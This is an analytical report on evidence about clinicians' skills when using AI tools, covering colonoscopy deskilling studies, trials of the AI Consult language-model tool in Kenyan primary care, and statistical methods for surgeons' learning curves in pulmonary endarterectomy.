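To work out what AI did in Poland, it helps to separate three rates for the same endoscopists, patients and period:

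- **With AI:** the detection rate when the software is on.
- **Unaided after exposure:** the rate when the software is off but the endoscopists have been using it.
- **Unaided without exposure:** the rate they would have had if they had never used it.

The effect of earlier AI use on skill or attention, which some trial designers call the skilling effect, is the difference between the unaided adenoma detection rate after exposure to AI and the unaided rate without earlier exposure. Budzyń and colleagues observed a rate of 25.3% with AI and an unaided rate of 22.4% after exposure. They could not observe the unaided rate without exposure during the winter, because all the endoscopists had used AI by then, so they used the autumn rate of 28.4% instead.

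If 28.4% is the right figure, exposure lowered unaided detection by 6 points, and switching the AI on recovered only 3 of them. A trial comparing AI days with non-AI days would then report a gain of 3 points, even though introducing AI had lowered detection by 3 points overall. Budzyń and colleagues argue that a similar effect may have exaggerated the benefit in earlier randomised trials, because the endoscopists in the control group were often also using AI on other patients.

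The Polish figures are also consistent with no deskilling. The winter patients may have had fewer adenomas, so that endoscopists who had never used AI would also have found them in 22.4% of examinations. AI would then have raised detection by 3 points. This would also explain why the rate with AI was lower than the autumn rate, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, interpret a fall in unaided detection more favourably. When software reliably marks polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort watching for them and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel. The letter's writers consider this dangerous only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular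 practice with it off. However, if the shift were harmless, detection with AI should be at least as high as detection was before, and the Polish figures do not show this.

The VA study avoids a weakened control group because it compared facilities that had the software with facilities that did not. Its gain of 4.9 points is therefore close to the difference between the detection rate with AI and the unaided rate without prior exposure to AI, although some examinations at the AI facilities would have been unaided. On this evidence, introducing the software raised detection overall. The study did not measure unaided performance after exposure, and Dominitz and colleagues say that the risk of deskilling remains undetermined.

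The 8-point gain in the pooled trials is about 3 points larger than the VA's. Weaker performance in the trials' control groups could explain the difference, but so could less frequent use of the software at the VA or differences between the patients. Researchers could test the first explanation with existing trial data. If exposure to the AI lowers unaided detection, the control group's detection rate should fall during a trial as its endoscopists gain experience with the AI.

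### Later evidence from Japan and Norway

Two other studies also measured unaided detection after endoscopists had used AI.

At the Japanese centre, half of the examination rooms had the software. Okumura and colleagues matched 2,356 colonoscopies done with it to 2,356 done without it between 2021 and 2023. There were 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). The researchers kept a running total of results, where a change in slope indicates a change in performance. Unaided detection improved among endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived, and did not change significantly among the rest.

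This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but the endoscopists might have improved even more without AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve through ordinary experience. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was experienced.

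The letter in *Endoscopy* notes that, in the Japanese data, endoscopists working without the software found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the software's boxes distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But endoscopists seem less likely to overlook an invasive cancer than a tiny polyp, so sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without software despite the matching. If so, the unaided detection rates may partly reflect that difference in patients.

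The Norwegian trial came closest to repeating the Polish comparison. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Pedersen and colleagues counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
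|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists gained from the software. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before AI was introduced and after it was removed (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted detection rate was higher after removal than before AI, but three of the seven, who had started with low rates, performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The other four went from 37.5% before AI to 38.8% after it. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

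Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. But their confidence intervals include a fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, and the Polish study's interval includes a fall as small as 1.6 points, so the two studies' results are statistically compatible.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, as they would be if a hospital's software failed for a day, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, as they would if the hospital gave up the software for good. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. Among the experienced Norwegians, the average examination after removal took place about four months later than the average one with AI, so a brief drop in performance could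 have gone unnoticed.

The Norwegian result does not show whether AI held back trainees' learning. The inexperienced endoscopists' examinations after the AI was removed took place, on average, 17 months later than those before it was introduced, yet their unaided performance had not clearly improved. They might have improved if they had never used the software, or they might already have reached a plateau. An editorial on the VA study, reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that the software could act as a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until it is removed.

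To measure deskilling properly, researchers would need unaided examinations from endoscopists who had used AI and endoscopists who had not, over the same months. The VA study had most of what they would need, including 97 facilities that had never had the software. If the 42 facilities with the software had switched it off on randomly chosen days, researchers could have compared unaided examinations between the two groups. The VA has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities.

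## AI Consult in Kenya from a first rollout to a randomised trial

AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' notes, was tested in an early study and a randomised trial in the same clinics within six months. The clinics belong to Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care centres in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised one-year internship, see most of its patients. In the early study, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, judging by their notes. In the trial, the tool had no clear effect on patients. These two headline results measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the benefit faded as clinicians got used to the tool.

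### From a button to a background check

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and received comments on the notes so far. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026) that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some staff they interviewed recalled being sceptical at first, or afraid the tool would replace them, and said trust grew with training and support from colleagues. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, use reached about 60% of visits.

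Clinicians' growing use of the tool does not show whether they were following the right advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged after the advice in 62% of cases. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have planned the harmful step before the tool recommended it, so 58% may overstate how often they followed harmful advice.

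Neither users' ratings nor Penda's own checks had revealed the problem. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated in 2024. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases early in the deployment and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be about 3 in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

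The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without the clinician pressing a button. Each time a clinician moves on from a finished part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the model GPT-4o checks the notes in the background. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still leave their decision unchanged. The new design no longer relies on clinicians to recognise when they need help. Obong'o's team had found that some skipped the tool when they felt confident about a case.

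### Half the clinicians get the new version

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the second version to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. The tool was available to 57 clinicians, and 49 worked without it. For the comparison group, the software ran in the background and recorded its alerts without showing them. The study covers 39,849 visits, although the published totals for the two groups add up to 39,579.

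The induction period lasted until 28 February and included initial training but no organised effort to increase use. During the main period, from 1 March to 18 April, Penda encouraged clinicians to act on the alerts.

To count errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales, and the researchers counted the two lowest scores as errors. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

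The published figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of the comparison group's visits and treatment errors in about 57%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary, suggests that these unusually high rates and the non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the reported reductions. A high starting rate matters most for the absolute benefit, which here was about seven fewer visits with treatment errors per 100. If the raters had found treatment errors in only 10% of visits, the same 13% relative reduction would have meant about one fewer such visit per 100.

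Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Random disagreement tends to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes. If the tool prompted clinicians to write down more of what they were already doing, the notes would improve more than the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

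OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

### A larger effect after the first month

The table shows the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, compared with those without it, and the 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
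| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

A study that ended in February would have found no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. But the confidence intervals are wide, and if the two periods are treated as independent samples, only the improvement in history-taking is statistically significant, and barely. The effect on investigations became slightly smaller.

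Penda's measure of response, the "left in red" rate, shows the change more clearly. This is the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. The next check will usually be yellow or green if a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, but the visit stays red if they ignore it. Penda could calculate the rate for both groups because the software also ran for the comparison group.

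At the start, the "left in red" rate was 35–40% in both groups. It later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool appear to have lowered their rate both by fixing more problems after an alert and by making fewer mistakes that set one off. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the comparison group's share stayed at 45–50%.

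A rough calculation, assuming that every visit left in red also started red, suggests that fewer first alerts and more frequent clearing of alerts contributed about equally to the fall in the left-in-red rate. On this assumption, clinicians initially cleared about 17% of the visits that started red, and by the end about 43%. Had they continued to clear only 17%, the fall in first alerts would have lowered the left-in-red rate from about 37% to 29%. The remaining fall to 20% came from clearing more alerts.

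The fall in first alerts is the best evidence that clinicians learned something from the tool, because it reflects what they wrote before seeing its advice on that part of the record. A change in the patients or in the alert thresholds would also have affected the comparison group's hidden alerts. But clinicians may partly have learned how to avoid alerts. For example, Penda had instructed the tool to show red when vital signs were missing, and a clinician could prevent that alert by entering them, without reasoning any better about the diagnosis. Unlike the colonoscopy researchers in Poland and Norway, the AI Consult researchers did not test clinicians with the tool switched off, so they could not tell whether the improvement would have lasted without it.

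The left in red rate also does not distinguish correct red alerts from wrong ones. Physicians found treatment errors more often in visits left in red for treatment (68%) than in those left in yellow (54%) or green (34%), so the colours are informative. But a clinician who obeyed every alert, including the wrong ones, would have a rate of zero. A falling rate could therefore reflect better calibrated reliance, growing automation bias, or both.

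### Why exposure alone cannot explain the change

Clinicians had more experience with the tool by March, but much else had changed too:

- **Speed.** Responses had slowed down as more clinicians used the tool at once. Engineers reworked the software so that an answer took less than three seconds on average.
- **Thresholds.** Penda rewrote the model's instructions so that it stopped asking for details that its clinicians did not routinely collect and tests that its clinics did not have.
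- **Coaching.** Managers and selected colleagues explained the tool's strengths and weaknesses and helped clinicians one to one. They also taught them to write notes during the visit, because advice that arrived after the patient had gone to the pharmacy was hard to act on.
- **Peer comparison.** Each clinician with the tool received their own left in red rate and learned which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by how they compared.

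Random assignment doesn't separate these influences, because clinicians with the tool received all of them over the same few weeks. Penda could have learned more by starting the coaching at different times in different clinics.

Clinicians with the tool averaged about 140 study visits each during the induction period, yet Penda found that their "left in red" rate was only slightly lower than the comparison group's. The rate fell much further after the software improved and coaching began. This timing is some evidence that exposure alone had done little, although it may have prepared clinicians to benefit from the coaching.

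Clinicians may also have responded weakly at first for reasons other than distrust of the tool. Red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. During that time, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The researchers could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Clinicians also gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and to 4–7% in each later week, which is consistent with the advice itself improving.

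Clinicians also varied around the average. At the 10th percentile, among the clinicians with the lowest left in red rates, the rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose again towards the end of the main period, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

### The trial that began four days later

The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended, and enrolled 9,691 patients before enrolment closed on 16 July. It assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

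The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency department care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, decided which events counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

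In an invented example of how this can happen, Clinic A has sicker patients than Clinic B, and the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both.

| Failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool helps at each clinic but appears harmful overall, because more of the patients treated with it come from the clinic where failure is common. The real trial had large imbalances of this kind. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of the others, while Pipeline had 2% and 13%. The analysis also allows for officers whose patients do unusually badly, so one busy officer with many failures affects the result less than they would affect the raw totals.

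The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it depends on how well the statistical model captures these differences. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which includes no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the model used for those estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the average.

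### Better notes, and red alerts half followed

The same panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 71% higher for the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on secondary results like these, not on the main outcome.

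Measures of specific decisions showed less improvement. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use among patients with fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or detection of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small. For example, the antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients with a fever of 38 °C or more.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That is far more than the share of cases in which officers did not follow the advice at all, so the panel must have objected to many decisions to follow it only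 in part.

In this sample, officers therefore failed to use good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. But 42 poor alerts are too few to say much about automation bias, and the sample left out visits in which the software wrongly showed green. If an officer took a green tick as proof that all was well, a review of red alerts would miss any resulting error.

### Like with like

The gap between the two studies shrinks when each result is set beside its counterpart.

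| | Rollout, main period | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, judged from notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of a better rating 74% higher |
| Treatment, judged from notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of a better rating 71% higher |
| Patients' results | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without (whole rollout) | 2.2% treatment failure with the tool, 2.0% without |

The rollout's results imply that the odds of an error-free diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.3 times as high with the tool. The trial found larger odds ratios, but it used different raters and scales, so this doesn't prove that the effect had grown. Still, there is no sign that the improvement in notes had disappeared. The rollout had not shown a clear benefit for patients either. Only 38.5% answered the follow-up call after eight days, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

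Effects on patients are hard to detect partly because most errors in the notes do not lead to a treatment failure. The raters found treatment errors in more than half of the comparison visits in the rollout, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if treatment errors caused half of all failures, 13% fewer errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.9%.

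The trial was far too small to detect a change like that. Its planners had calculated how many patients they would need if the tool halved failures, from 2% to 1%. The comparison group's failure rate was 2.0%, as planned, although Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a lower event rate than expected. The greater problem was the assumption that the tool would halve that rate. Under the planners' other assumptions, a trial would need about 128,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 13% reduction in failures. This trial had about a 12% chance. Its result is therefore compatible with the benefit one might have expected from the rollout, and also with no benefit.

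Selection of good results is unlikely to explain the gap. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the trial, announced it on 11 March, less than two weeks into the rollout's main period, so the trial was going ahead before anyone knew the rollout's final results.

### Do reviewers of notes and doctors on site agree?

Better notes are useful evidence of better care only if people who see the patients also notice an improvement. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. They wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.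 The health workers' plans did not affect anyone's care.

Among the 491 patients seen after the researchers fixed a fault in the order of the plans, the on-site physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The share was about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Academic physicians then reviewed the notes of 59 of the patients, with two reviewers for each patient. The table compares their ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients, by how much less often each group found a problem in the revised plan than in the original.

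| Problem in the plan | Reviewers of notes | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 15.8 points less often | 3.6 points less often |
| Risk of short-term harm | 12.5 points less often | 5.0 points less often |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.4 points less often | 6.5 points less often |

All three differences were statistically significant for the reviewers, and none were for the on-site physicians. When asked which plan would do less harm, the reviewers chose the revised one in 38% of ratings and the original in 13%. The on-site physicians chose the revised one for 34% of patients and the original for 41%.

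With 59 patients, the disagreement about errors could still be due to chance, though chance is a less plausible explanation for the disagreement about which plan was less harmful. The sample was also unusual because the researchers chose patients for whom the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two versions very differently. Choosing original plans with especially bad ratings should, if anything, favour the revised versions in the on-site physicians' ratings, because some of those bad ratings would have been too harsh by chance.

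The reviewers may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's comments changed these patients' care plans, and the reviewers valued the changes more than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more specialist training and may have understood the long-term risk better, while the on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the treatment.

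Laboratory tests provided a check independent of either group's opinion. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They missed about as many real cases as before. They still reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The health workers were also poor at choosing between good and bad advice, if the on-site physician's plan is the standard. The published averages imply that they followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Each saw only 25 to 40 patients in the study, so they might have become more selective with longer use.

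The Nigerian study used a different tool, and its health workers had less clinical responsibility than Penda's officers, so it cannot show whether the Kenyan reviewers overestimated the benefit, or by how much. But it does show that reviewers who only read the notes may see a much larger improvement than a doctor who has met the patient. The better ratings in both Kenyan studies are therefore weaker evidence of better care than they appear.

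### Earlier users in both groups

Officers' use of AI Consult before the trial may also have reduced the difference between its two groups. Agweyu and colleagues randomised the officers again, in blocks of four, six or eight, and did not keep the groups from the rollout. They do not report how many officers had already used AI Consult, but many must have, because the first version was available at every clinic in 2024 and 57 clinicians had the second version until 18 April.

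If all 103 officers had taken part in the rollout and the new assignment was independent of the old one, about 28 of the 52 officers in the tool group and about 27 of the 51 in the comparison group would already have used the second version. Staff turnover would make the real numbers smaller.

If so, the trial compared two groups that each mixed experienced and new users, only one of which currently had the tool. It did not compare either kind of user with people who had never used it. Officers in the comparison group may have kept good habits from the rollout, which would make the tool's benefit look smaller. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the opposite concern, that exposure to AI might have made doctors worse at working without it and so made its benefit look larger. The same could be true in Kenya if officers had come to depend on the alerts.

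Officers could also learn from colleagues. One clinician in the rollout survey described a "ripple effect on non users of AI" as notes improved. In the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, but it affected only 45 visits. None of this removed the difference in note quality, so it seems unlikely to explain the trial's main result by itself.

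Less coaching is another plausible explanation. The trial's organisers added no incentives to use the tool, and officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. With coaching like Penda's in March, they might have followed more alerts and prevented more failures. But the notes were still better with the tool, so this benefit did not depend on fresh coaching. Officers may have kept habits from the rollout, and Penda's routine audits and feedback were still in place.

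The trial's results by date could help separate these explanations. Agweyu and colleagues compared the tool's effect between groups of patients and between times of day, but they report no analysis by week or by each officer's number of visits with the tool. With 196 treatment failures in twelve weeks, a trend in failures would be almost impossible to detect. The 2,000 reviewed notes are more promising, and the researchers plan to release them, with the model's advice and the panel's ratings, within a year of publication. If the data include dates and a code for each officer, anyone could check whether the difference in ratings grew or shrank as officers gained experience. If they also include each officer's group in the rollout, anyone could check whether earlier users in the comparison group wrote better notes than colleagues who had never had the second version.

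## Fitting a surgeon's learning curve in pulmonary endarterectomy

Surgical researchers have compared surgeons' results with their experience for decades, a kind of analysis that the Kenyan data may also allow. They plot a learning curve, with the number of operations a surgeon has done on the horizontal axis and a measure of performance, such as operating time or deaths, on the vertical axis.

Pulmonary endarterectomy is an operation for people in whom old clots obstruct the arteries of the lungs and strain the heart. *Quantifying the learning curve for pulmonary thromboendarterectomy* (Sihag, Le and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons open the chest, cool the patient to 18 °C and stop the circulation for up to 20 minutes for each lung while they clear the scarred material from its arteries. The operation is dangerous enough that researchers can look for learning in the death rate,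 which is too low for this in most kinds of surgery.

### Four features of a curve

Ramsay, Wallace and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing the learning curve effect in health technologies*, wanted methods that could estimate a learning curve's starting level, its rate of learning, and the plateau where performance stops changing. Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples (2016), in *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, added a fourth feature, the duration of learning, or the number of cases a surgeon needs to reach the plateau.

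The duration of learning matters because it largely determines how many patients are harmed by a surgeon's inexperience. Suppose two surgeons both start with a 20% complication rate and improve in a straight line to 5%, one over 20 operations and the other over 100. While they are learning, their complication rates average 7.5 percentage points above the final 5%, so the first surgeon's patients suffer 1.5 extra complications and the second surgeon's suffer 7.5.

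A surgeon's results can plateau at a level that other surgeons would consider poor, so Papachristofi and colleagues recommend asking experts to set the required standard separately.

### Graphs, split series and fitted curves

Ramsay, Grant and colleagues (2001), in *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies*, searched the medical literature and found 272 studies that had formally assessed a learning curve. Of these, 95% were case series, which follow consecutive patients without a comparison group, so a change in the patients can be mistaken for a change in the surgeon's skill.

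The methods were mostly crude. According to the journal version of the review, *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies* (Ramsay, Grant and colleagues, 2000), researchers in 60% of the studies split the series into early and late cases and compared the averages. Researchers in 44% presented a graph or table without a statistical test, and they fitted a line or curve in only 9%. Some studies used more than one method.

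Ramsay's team tried the methods on one surgeon's first 190 laparoscopic fundoplications, keyhole operations for acid reflux. When they split the series into quarters, the average operating time was 104 minutes for the first 50 cases and 86, 79 and 76 for the later groups. Only the first group differed significantly from the others, so learning seemed to take 50 cases. When they split the series into thirds, the first group again differed from the others, but it now contained 70 cases. Comparing early and late groups can therefore show that performance changed, but the apparent timing of the change depends largely on how the researcher groups the cases.

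Curve fitting avoids arbitrary groups, but the researcher has to choose a shape. The team fitted 12 shapes to the operating times, and several fitted about equally well. These predicted 80 to 85 minutes for the hundredth operation, but 105 to 205 minutes for the first. Surgeons improve fastest at the start, when there are the fewest cases from which to estimate their performance, so the starting level is often the least certain feature of a curve.

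If surgeons each improve suddenly but at different points, their average curve declines smoothly and matches none of their individual curves. Some statistical models estimate each person's curve along with the general pattern. Ramsay and colleagues found that researchers in psychology and engineering already used these models, but medical researchers had hardly tried them.

Bouché, Falkenrodt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning curves in orthopedic and trauma surgery*, reviewed 216 studies and found that the most common method, used in 75 of them, was still to compare the first cases with later ones. They found no established test for whether one learning curve is faster than another.

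### The cumulative sum chart

In some specialties, researchers now prefer the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Nocera, Wiedemann and colleagues found it in about two-thirds of the 167 analyses they covered in *Learning curves in robotic and laparoscopic colorectal surgery* (2026). The chart plots a running total of the differences between a surgeon's results and a target. For an outcome such as death, each operation scores 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, and the researcher subtracts the target rate from each score and adds the difference to the total.

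With a target of 10%, each death adds 0.9 to the total and each survival subtracts 0.1. A surgeon's first 30 operations might look like this:

| Operations | Deaths | Change in total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 11–20 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 21–30 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The line rises while the surgeon's results are worse than the target, stays level while they match it, and falls while they are better. Its height shows the accumulated excess, so after 30 operations this surgeon has had one more death than the target allows, even though the latest results are good.

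The chart requires no assumption about the shape of the learning curve, and a hospital can update it after every operation. For the fundoplications, Ramsay's team set a target rate of 10% for complications during surgery. The line rose over at least the first 40 cases, was roughly level from case 70 to case 100, and then fell, as expected if the surgeon was learning.

But the slope can also change by chance. A surgeon whose true death rate is always 10% will have no deaths in about 35% of runs of ten operations, and three or more in about 7%. The basic chart has no rule for telling such runs from real change, and it does not estimate the learning rate or the plateau. Unless the researcher adjusts the target for each patient, a change in how ill the patients are will also look like a change in the surgeon's performance.

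A variant called the LC-CUSUM adds a formal rule that assumes a trainee is not yet competent and signals once there is enough evidence of competence. Ahmadi Nadi, Steiner and Stevens (2025), in *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics*, point out that users must first define both adequate and inadequate performance, and that many operations have no accepted standard for either.

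Researchers who study operating time often use the surgeon's own average as the target instead of setting a standard. This produces a misleading chart. Suppose five operations take 120, 110, 100, 90 and 80 minutes. The average is 100, so the running total of differences from it goes 20, 30, 30, 20, 0. These totals form an arch that peaks in the middle, and researchers commonly take the peak as the end of learning. Yet this surgeon was still improving by 10 minutes with each operation. Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022), in *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al*, criticised a study that had divided such an arch into three phases of learning, even though operating times had fallen in a roughly straight line.

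The peak also moves when researchers add more cases. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, used records from surgical robots made by their employer, Intuitive Surgical. For the same 495 surgeons, who had taken up robotic hernia repair quickly, the peak came at case 14 when the team charted the first 50 operations and at case 37 when they charted the first 100.

### Time, complications or death

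Operating time is the most common measure of surgical learning, and Nocera's team found that 80% of the analyses used it. Every operation provides a value, so even a short series can show a trend. But a surgeon may become faster without becoming safer, and an operation may take less time because the assistants have improved.

Different measures can also give different learning periods for the same kind of surgery. Nocera and colleagues pooled results for colon operations and estimated that operating time levelled off after 38 cases. Major complications levelled off after 18 but fell again after 67, and the rate of switching to open surgery fell more steeply after 75. In a trial of cleft palate repair, *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* (2025), operating time fell, then levelled off at about 30 operations for the two surgeons new to the technique.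 The rate of fistulas, holes that open in the repaired palate, stayed the same.

Sihag and colleagues had a similar result for pulmonary endarterectomy in Boston. They divided the hospital's first 134 operations into thirds. The team learned a great deal as measured by the average time without circulation, which fell from 44 minutes in the first third to 31 in the last. Deaths within 30 days did not improve, with 0, 3 and 2 in successive thirds. The researchers put the turning points at 22 and 95 cases, using a CUSUM with the series' own average as its target, so these numbers probably depend partly on how many operations they included.

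Death matters far more to patients than operating time, but it gives much less information per operation. A researcher would need about 430 operations in each half of a series to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% in the first half to 5% in the second. Few surgeons perform that many of any high-risk operation.

### Three surgeons and 727 operations

Papachristofi and colleagues chose death in hospital as their outcome. They used the records of all 727 patients who had a pulmonary endarterectomy at Papworth Hospital between January 1997 and August 2011. Three surgeons performed about 236, 344 and 147 of the operations. Since no other UK hospital did the operation, the order of cases was a good record of each surgeon's experience, apart from any training abroad.

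The researchers modelled the logit of the risk of death, *p*, which is the logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A risk of 50% has a logit of 0, and a risk of 1.8% has a logit of about −4. Using the logit keeps the predicted risk between 0 and 100% and makes it easy to adjust for a patient's characteristics. The researchers adjusted only for age, because too many records lacked other details.

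The researchers compared four curve shapes for each surgeon. In the table, *x* is the case number, and α, β and γ are parameters they estimated from the data. The last column gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

| Shape | Logit of risk at case *x* | Final risk for surgeons 1, 2 and 3 | BIC, surgeon 3 |
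|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | α + β*x* | Falls towards zero | 72.5 |
| Logarithmic | α + β log(*x* + 1) | Falls towards zero | 67.7 |
| Power | α + β(*x* + 1)^−γ | Almost zero, 0.02%, 0.8% | 71.5 |
| Exponential | α + β exp(−γ*x*) | 6.7%, 3.5%, 1.8% | 70.4 |

For each surgeon, either the linear or the logarithmic curve had the best score. The researchers rejected both because these curves imply that a surgeon with enough practice would eventually lose no patients, which is implausible for this operation. The power and exponential curves can level off above zero. Their scores were similar, but the power curve's final risks were far too low, while the exponential curve's were close to the 2–5% that experts considered realistic. The researchers therefore chose the exponential curve mainly on medical grounds. This was reasonable, but it means the data alone did not establish that these surgeons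 had reached a plateau.

### The two-phase model

An exponential curve approaches its plateau without ever reaching it, so it has no point at which learning ends. To estimate one, Papachristofi and colleagues divided each surgeon's series at a case number τ:

- Before case τ, logit(*p*) = β exp(−γ(*x* − τ)).
- From case τ on, logit(*p*) = β.

At case τ the exponential term equals 1, so the two parts join. The plateau is β, the duration of learning is τ, and γ controls the rate. These three parameters determine the starting level, so it is not a separate parameter.

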